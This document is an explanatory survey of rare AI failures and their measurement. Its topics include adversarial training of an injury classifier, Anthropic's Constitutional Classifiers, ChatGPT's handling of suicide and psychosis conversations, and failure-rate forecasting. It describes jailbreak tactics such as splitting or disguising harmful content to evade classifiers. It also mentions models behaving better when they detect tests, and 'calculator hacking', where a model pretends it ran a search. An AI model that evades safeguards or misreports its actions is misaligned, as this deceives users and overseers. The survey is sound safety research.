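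The disagreement is partly about degree, because a language model gives almost every possible answer some probability. A solution with a one-in-a-billion chance is not strictly new when training makes it common, but no practical test would have found it beforehand. The evidence suggests that GRPO mostly improves reliability with ordinary amounts of training. Longer training and better methods can extend the range of problems a model solves if it sometimes succeeds or can generalise from related successes.

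### Harmful acts that never come up in training

The arithmetic for rare successes also applies to rare harmful acts. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of a million attempts, and training samples 100,000 attempts. The act has about a 90% chance of never occurring during training. If the rate stays the same after deployment, it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion conversations.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that standard methods directly lower the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. If it does occur, the penalty can be strong. One harmful attempt in a group of eight otherwise good ones gets an advantage of about −2.65. But each penalty makes the act less likely to occur again in training, so later penalties become rarer. In a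 simple model with one score per answer and plain gradient descent on the average reward, the probability p of the act changes at each step by about

−c · p²

where c depends mainly on the learning rate. Each halving of p then takes about twice as long as the one before.

Zhao and colleagues observed a similar slowdown in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and penalised toxic continuations. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of all continuations containing a word from a list, mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little further progress. A method that searched for bad outputs reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

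The way the updates work suggests that a harmful act too rare to be sampled will survive the training of a large chatbot, but this experiment does not establish that, and generalisation could weaken the inference. The model uses the same parameters for many situations, so penalties for common harmful acts may also make a related, unsampled one less likely. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw this kind of generalisation for a useful action. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle, but its probability of switching to it there still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned to switch tools on the other types. An unsampled act can also become less likely because training makes other answers more likely.

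This probably helps more when the rare act closely resembles common ones. All the obstacles in the game followed the same rule, but a harmful act might depend on an unusual request or situation with no close counterpart in training.

For some requests, the model rarely samples a safe answer. If every sampled answer is equally unsafe, GRPO again has no differences in reward to learn from. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that adding a reward for variety can then spread probability across different unsafe answers without making safe ones more likely.

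Experiments with software agents suggest that generalisation is incomplete. *MiRL* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks by typing commands, and found that rewarding only the final result did not consistently reduce their bad habits. The paper's method starts training attempts from points where the agent tends to go wrong, which makes the mistakes easier to sample. It reduced several of the habits, but printing a binary file as text, which was already rare, stayed at about 5%.

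## Training a classifier against failures it almost never makes

Reinforcement learning directly penalises a harmful act only when the model happens to sample it. In adversarial training, people or programs instead search for inputs on which a model fails, and developers then train the model on those inputs with the correct labels. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a classifier that already failed very rarely.

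The task used an injury in a story as an invented catastrophe. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury. Anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise counted as an injury, including illness and death. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury and blocked the sentence if the probability was above a threshold. The language model then tried again, up to 100 times. Blocking a harmless sentence therefore only led to another attempt, but letting an injury through counted as a catastrophic failure.

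### Why more ordinary stories stop helping

About 2.4% of the language model's ordinary continuations described an injury. Even before adversarial training, the classifier missed only 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 continuations. At that rate, labelling another 166,000 random continuations, as many as the first training set contained, would turn up only about three more misses. Most of the rest would be harmless sentences that the classifier already scores correctly by a wide margin, so they would produce almost no gradient.

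Ziegler and colleagues had already used simple rules to include more injuries in the first training set. One rule selected snippets that contained the word "sliced" and a weapon but no words for food. These rules raised the share of injuries to 10%, but such rules mainly find injuries described in obvious wording, which a classifier soon learns to catch.

The team estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 filtered continuations, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor using the team's best tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. These costs aren't directly comparable, because random sampling finds failures that ordinary use would produce, while the contractors could write sentences that the language model might never have written.

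### Searching, labelling and retraining

Adversarial training repeated four steps:

1. Train the classifier on all the labelled examples so far.
2. Ask people to write or edit story snippets until one describes an injury but the classifier gives it a probability below 5%.
3. Ask human labellers whether each snippet really describes an injury.
4. Add the labelled snippets to the training data and start again.

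In the first of three rounds, contractors worked by hand. In the second, GPT-3, a large language model of the time, paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier labelled harmless. In the third, contractors used software that showed what affected the classifier's score and suggested wording changes.

| Training data | Snippets | Labelled as injuries |
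|---|---|---|
| First training set | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The researchers removed one snippet from the first training set for each one they added, so that every classifier trained on the same number. About 11% of the snippets in the final mix came from the search.

Many of the apparent failures were not failures. Contractors were supposed to submit only snippets that contained an injury, but fewer than half of the handwritten snippets were labelled as containing one, and only 21% of the paraphrases were. The classifier was therefore usually correct when it accepted a paraphrase, probably because the rewording had removed the injury or the original had not clearly contained one.

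The researchers also tried some shortcuts, without measuring them rigorously. Training the classifier on the found examples three to five times more often had almost no effect. The fading of weights seen in the experiment on cats and dogs does not explain this, because later checks showed that the classifier trained on the found examples had not fitted them. The team also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. These snippets often caused false alarms instead of missed injuries, and they lacked variety.

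### A very strict threshold

Much of the system's reliability came from its threshold. To see how strict the threshold could be without lowering quality, the researchers asked people to compare filtered continuations with unfiltered ones. A score of 50% would mean that filtering did not affect quality. The researchers chose thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the classifier blocked a continuation even when it estimated only a 0.3% probability of injury. These thresholds rejected about a quarter of all harmless continuations, but the filtered ones still scored between 49.2% and 49.6%.

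Such a strict threshold does little harm in story writing because a story can continue in many ways, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of all harmless questions would be much less useful. Ziegler and colleagues say their result may not apply to other kinds of text generation.

### Twice as long to find a failure

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
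| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered continuations | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after adversarial training, with or without the tool. On ordinary stories, the training produced no measurable improvement. The estimated failure rate fell slightly, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely (0 to 7 per 100,000 before and 0 to 5.6 after). Filtering with the first classifier had already cut the share of continuations with injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%.

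The final classifier caught most of the snippets that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones that nobody had found yet, not new ones caused by the training. They also seemed somewhat less blatant than the earlier classifiers' failures, although this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

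The doubling is a modest gain, because a contractor with the tool still needed less than half an hour to get an injury past the final classifier. That would hardly stop someone with a strong reason to try.

### The team's later view

The team later said that its results were weaker than it had hoped and that its first announcement had been too positive. It had originally aimed for a classifier in which nobody could find any failure, but adversarial training neither lowered the failure rate on random stories nor removed the most blatant failures. After publication, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, below even the strict threshold.

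The classifier learned surprisingly little from the found examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets in the validation set as harmless, although people had labelled 67% of them as injuries. With only 304 million parameters, it may have been too small to learn much from a few thousand difficult examples.

The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising typical signs that a contractor had rewritten a snippet. It would then give snippets with those signs higher scores without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. This would explain why searching became slower while the failure rate on ordinary stories hardly changed, but the team did not test this explanation.

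Some of the problems came from how the team organised the search. It told contractors to get the score as low as possible, which encouraged them to write borderline injuries, such as a hint that somebody had died the day before. It also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted snippets, so contractors could keep using a trick that worked. More frequent retraining might have forced them to look for different failures. For these reasons, the team did not see the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work.

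### Writing the rare examples from rules

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has since used language models to write most of the rare examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to block jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that works for most harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Their method has five steps:

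1. People write a list of rules, called a constitution, that describes which kinds of content to block and which to allow. For example, a recipe for mustard is allowed but one for mustard gas is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests of each kind, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Another language model removes any refusals that the first one wrote by accident.
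4. Programs vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. Developers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears, so that it can stop the answer partway through.

People do not have to label each example, because the rule used to generate the example determines its label. When a new danger comes up, developers can add a rule and generate new examples.

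Adding training examples based on the rules for harmless content improved detection of harmful content by over 40%, even though the training data already included other harmless text. The researchers had set a limit on false alarms, so a classifier that confused school chemistry with weapons chemistry needed a higher threshold for flagging text and missed more real attacks.

### Detection, false refusals and cost

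In a test with cash prizes, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions past an early version of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, but this version was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the rules defining harmless content, generated more varied examples and adjusted the thresholds. They tested it on artificial jailbreak attempts, including types left out of the training data. Claude blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

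False alarms were much more common near the boundary between harmless and harmful content. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions, so limited ability in chemistry may explain some of the false alarms.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system and described the results in a post on its website, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of the 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions, four got past all of them, one with a universal jailbreak. This took several days and about 3,700 hours of combined effort. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough. Still, the result shows that the generated examples had not covered every kind of attack.

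### A cheaper version

Attackers had learned to split up or disguise harmful content so that the question and the answer each looked harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. They then reduced the computation required by using a small classifier to check everything and a larger one to check only suspicious exchanges.

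In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses numbers the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then decides whether to block the exchange based on a weighted average of their scores. The two classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either alone.

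The researchers compared the versions by counting serious attacks. An attack was serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the useful detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
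| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in extra computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports an 87% drop in false refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That drop overstates the effect of the new design, because the 2025 figure came from a different set of rules and a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

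The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on a single serious attack. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious attacks. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the first would have at most one about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed some of the questions and prizes between systems. No participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the prize programme found some for the third, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

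### Found and generated examples compared

Found examples are known to fool the current classifier, but they are often unrealistic because people write them to get a low score from it. Generated examples can look more like ordinary requests, but a language model writes them, so they may differ from what people actually ask. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve their classifiers further.

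Both kinds of example leave gaps. Contractors tend to repeat tricks that work, so thousands of found examples may cover only a few kinds of failure. Generated examples can cover every rule in many languages and styles, and Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of variation generally improved detection. But generated examples are likely to miss attacks unlike anything in the rules or the list of known jailbreaks.

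Labels are a problem for both methods because the most useful examples are close to the boundary. In the injury project, two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets but 10.2% of those found by the search. Generated examples get their labels automatically, but the text may not match the rule. Sharma and colleagues also had a language model invent new attacks and similar but harmless requests. They left these out of the 2025 system's training data because many of the "harmless" requests were too close to the forbidden ones.

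Even a correct label can mislead a classifier that has to judge an answer before it is complete. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. If the probe had to predict the final label at every token, training would push its estimate towards 50% on this shared beginning, although nothing harmful had appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the loss at each position t a weight proportional to

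exp(z(t))

where z(t) is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. A low score gets almost no weight, so the probe can treat the beginning as harmless in both exchanges. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which discourages false alarms.

Developers train mostly on generated examples and rely on people to find what those examples leave out. Cunningham and colleagues discovered the split attacks and the disguised attacks by further testing the older system. They warn that developers who test only on artificial attacks may end up with a classifier that does well on those and poorly on others.

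## ChatGPT and conversations about suicide and psychosis

Unlike someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot, a person in a mental health crisis may not ask for anything forbidden, so the chatbot has to recognise the crisis and reply well. Crises come up in a tiny share of conversations, clinicians often disagree about the best reply, and a bad reply could endanger a life.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common such conversations are and describes how the company trained ChatGPT to handle them. It covers psychosis (losing contact with reality, as in delusions or hallucinations), mania (abnormally high mood and energy), suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

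| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The numbers of people come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which assumes about 800 million weekly users. The signs are not diagnoses, and some people show more than one kind. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a later total of more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares stayed the same, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

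Random sampling is a slow way to collect training examples, because a million messages drawn at random would include only about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania and 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts.

### Guides, clinicians and training

OpenAI first wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and the replies ChatGPT should and should not give. Outside experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI then trained the model, changed the product and measured the results. It repeats the process where the results are not good enough.

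In one published example, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but says that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by grading replies from different models. OpenAI did not say which training method or how many examples it used. Some of the changes did not involve training, such as wider access to crisis hotlines and a system that passes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

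### High scores on hard cases

To test the update, OpenAI collected more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each topic. An automated grader checked whether the replies followed the guides. Clinicians also rated about 1,800 replies, comparing the new model with GPT-4o. The table shows the results for the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in October 2025.

| Topic | Automated score, August version | Automated score, October version | Drop in bad replies in ordinary use since August | Drop in bad replies from GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
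|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 80% | 42% |

For ordinary use, a bad reply means any reply that doesn't fully follow the guides, so many of them may not have been dangerous.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. This makes the tests useful for finding weaknesses, but it lowers the scores. A score of 91% on the suicide test therefore does not mean that ChatGPT replies badly to 9% of suicidal users.

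Selecting test conversations that an earlier model handled badly can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each reply badly in a random 10% of conversations. If the test included only the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August version still scored 27% on psychosis and related problems, but selection may account for part of the rise to 92%.

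The figures for ordinary use avoid this problem, but OpenAI published only the relative drop. A 65% drop could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Out of 1.2 million people a week, 42,000 would receive a bad reply at a rate of 3.5%, and 4,200 at 0.35%. The figures also cover only the conversations that OpenAI's detection system finds. If that system misses the same indirect hints as the chatbot, the worst failures may go uncounted.

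### When clinicians disagree about the answer

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of judgements about whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A common correction is

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each clinician approves half of all replies, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed agreement of 74% becomes 0.48 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. If each approves 80%, chance agreement is 68% and the corrected figure is 0.19.

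To see what this does to training, suppose every reply has a correct label and each clinician gets it wrong at random with probability e. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

At 74% agreement, e is about 15%. A chatbot trained on one clinician's labels would get the wrong signal on about 15% of its good replies, and a perfect chatbot would score only about 85% with that clinician. OpenAI's scores of 91 to 97% therefore measure how well replies match the company's guides, as an automated grader applies them, and a typical clinician might approve fewer replies.

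Random errors also make a real improvement look smaller. If bad replies fell by 65%, from 40% to 14%, clinicians with this error rate would report a drop of only 42%, from 43% to 25%. This could explain why the clinicians found smaller improvements than OpenAI's other measurements showed, although the clinicians' comparison also used a different older model.

A majority vote of three clinicians would cut random errors from 15% to about 6%, but it cannot resolve differences in the standards they apply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. Differences between the replies accounted for only 9 to 30% of the variation in ratings, depending on the scale. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about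 those involving attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

On a scale of how clearly a reply set out the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2. Of the replies that a particular colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave 96% a 2. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if it recommended professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, so a model trained on the average learns a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

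Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such differences are, and they rated single replies without the rest of a conversation. But the study gives a good reason to keep individual ratings instead of only the average.

### More precise questions

Clinicians agree more when the questions are specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians use a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. The form belongs to VERA-MH, a safety test from the mental health company Spring Health. Chance-corrected agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between their consensus and an automated grader using the same form was 0.81.

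Automated graders can be much too lenient without this kind of checking. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial on 75 conversations in which the grader gave the top rating 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46%.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between broad and specific questions. Clinicians chose the same severity level for suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, but agreed on 83.3% of questions about how well the chatbot had explored that risk. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

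The people who write a detailed form have to settle some of the questions that clinicians using it would otherwise disagree about. For example, a chatbot gets a lower rating on VERA-MH if it fails to tell or remind users that it is an AI. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about this, but clinicians using the form don't have to decide it.

### Why most alarms can be false

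OpenAI also has to find these conversations among hundreds of millions of others. Its 2025 post gives no accuracy figures for its detection system, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 0.15% of whom show such signs, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
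|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms (about 12%) are correct. For psychosis and mania, at a rate of 0.07%, about 6% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its suicide alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of the other users.

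Counting every alarm in the example as a real case would also inflate the prevalence estimate, putting the share of users with signs of suicidal planning at 1.14%, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports, and that detecting a useful share of cases means accepting some false alarms.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. By the threshold formula in the section on photographs, acting on these alarms is worthwhile if a missed case is more than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to accept if the action is showing a hotline number, but harder if it is calling the police. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It also wrote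 that harmful content usually got past its filters because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was. Lowering the threshold would catch more of this content but also flag more harmless conversations.

### Wrong labels can outnumber real cases

The same arithmetic applies when people label training data. Suppose 150 of 100,000 conversations show signs of suicidal planning, and labellers mislabel 1% of both these and the ordinary conversations. They correctly label about 149 of the real cases, but also give the suicide label to about 999 ordinary conversations. About 87% of the examples with that label are wrong.

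The labelling mistakes do little harm to the common class, where they affect 1% of conversations, but in the rare class they outnumber the real examples by almost seven to one. Re-weighting makes the problem worse because it gives every mislabelled conversation in the rare class the same extra weight as a real case.

A second group of labellers could remove most of the false labels by checking the 1,148 conversations with the suicide label. If they also make mistakes 1% of the time, independently of the first group, about 147 real cases and 10 false ones keep the label, so 94% of the labels are correct. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a dark joke or a song lyric that misled one labeller may well mislead another.

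Checking only the positive labels also leaves missed cases in the ordinary class. The example has one or two of these, but there would be more if people often overlooked indirect hints. Finding them would mean rechecking almost 99,000 conversations.

### Danger that builds over many messages

Sometimes no single message reveals the danger. A question that looks harmless by itself may mean something different if the user said an hour earlier that they felt hopeless. Labelling each message separately would miss this, and long conversations of this kind are a small fraction of the already rare conversations about suicide or psychosis.

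In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might recommend a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its safety rules. Longer conversations would be riskier even if every reply were equally reliable. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply.

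The October report put reliability at over 95% on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described further training on warning signs that emerge gradually. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes to carry relevant facts from one conversation to another. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

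In OpenAI's tests, safe replies in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting scores. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

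### What independent tests found

OpenAI's models do well in independent comparisons, but the tests also show a weakness that high overall scores can hide. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in 125 configurations, with 200 simulated conversations for each configuration. Some conversations involved no risk, and others involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on the suicide conversations, with 96.4 out of 100.

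Across all configurations, the average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, which includes finding out what a clinician would need to know about the danger. GPT-4o both played the patients and graded the conversations. Its grades matched clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but relying on an OpenAI model makes the test less independent. One of the paper's authors also now works at OpenAI. The test does not include psychosis as a risk, so it can't be used to check the largest rise in OpenAI's automated scores.

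*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found many more failures in simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17. Overall, the 18 chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria that applied. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, 14.0%. Instructions that gave the user's age range and asked the chatbot to put safety first reduced the overall rate to 24.9%.

With the instructions, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. These figures are averages over all the chatbots, not results for ChatGPT. They are also higher than they would be for a single conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed it in any version of the same scenario.

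Recognising a risk was not enough to prevent failure either. Mock and colleagues examined the written reasoning of nine chatbots, none of them from OpenAI. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not include a plan for all the required steps, 58% failed. When it identified the risk and included a full plan, 14% failed.

The two tests' overall scores aren't directly comparable because their scenarios and scoring rules differ, but both tests found gaps in how chatbots follow up on signs of risk. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, which is also a limitation of generated jailbreaks. SAFE-Teen also tested models outside the ChatGPT app, so its results may not reflect all of the app's protections. Both studies compare different chatbots rather than ChatGPT before and after October 2025, so they can't confirm OpenAI's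 claim that it reduced bad replies by 65 to 80%.

### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two other plaintiffs who say months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis.

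The courts' decisions so far have been mostly about procedure. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. This was not a finding that ChatGPT caused harm. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from an organisation representing plaintiffs, says the cases were coordinated because they share questions of law and fact.

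In October 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists claims that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and reinforced delusions, and notes that no court has established them. The states coordinated their complaints and used the same lawyers, so the eight complaints are not independent evidence. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in them.

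If the chat logs in these lawsuits are accurate and complete, developers could learn from them how a long conversation went wrong. But developers can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because people rarely sue over conversations that ended safely. A death after such a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it, since many people who confide in ChatGPT are already at high risk.

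## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

Lawsuits can show that a chatbot sometimes fails, but estimating how often requires a sample of conversations. When failures are rare, even a large sample may contain none. The true rate could then be zero, or too low to detect with a sample of that size.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests a model on n randomly chosen messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

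(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion messages. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

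The rule assumes that the test messages are a random sample of future use, the tests are independent, and the developer recognises every failure. If the developer misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Measuring a rate takes far more tests than putting a limit on it. A sample of n messages contains np failures on average, and this number typically varies by about √(np) from sample to sample. The relative error, meaning the typical error divided by the true rate, is therefore about

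1/√(np)

An error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. At a rate of one in a million, that means 100 million messages.

### Replaying old conversations

Safety tests usually consist of difficult or hostile requests, so the share of failures on them says little about the share in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on ordinary conversations before its release:

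1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade the answers for each known kind, and use the share of failures as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

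The company analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow this use of their data. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lies about using a tool.

Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to distinguish from real use, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of traditional tests.

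### How good were the forecasts?

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

Most of these forecasts were retrospective. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) states that the researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the rates in real use. However, those forecasts relied on a software update made after GPT-5.4's release, so they were not strictly pre-release forecasts.

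A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Large changes matter most for safety, but a developer cannot know before the release which rates will change.

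The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused failures before. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests were right in 7.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the mix of conversations then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. It caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect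 that their software generated answers differently from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

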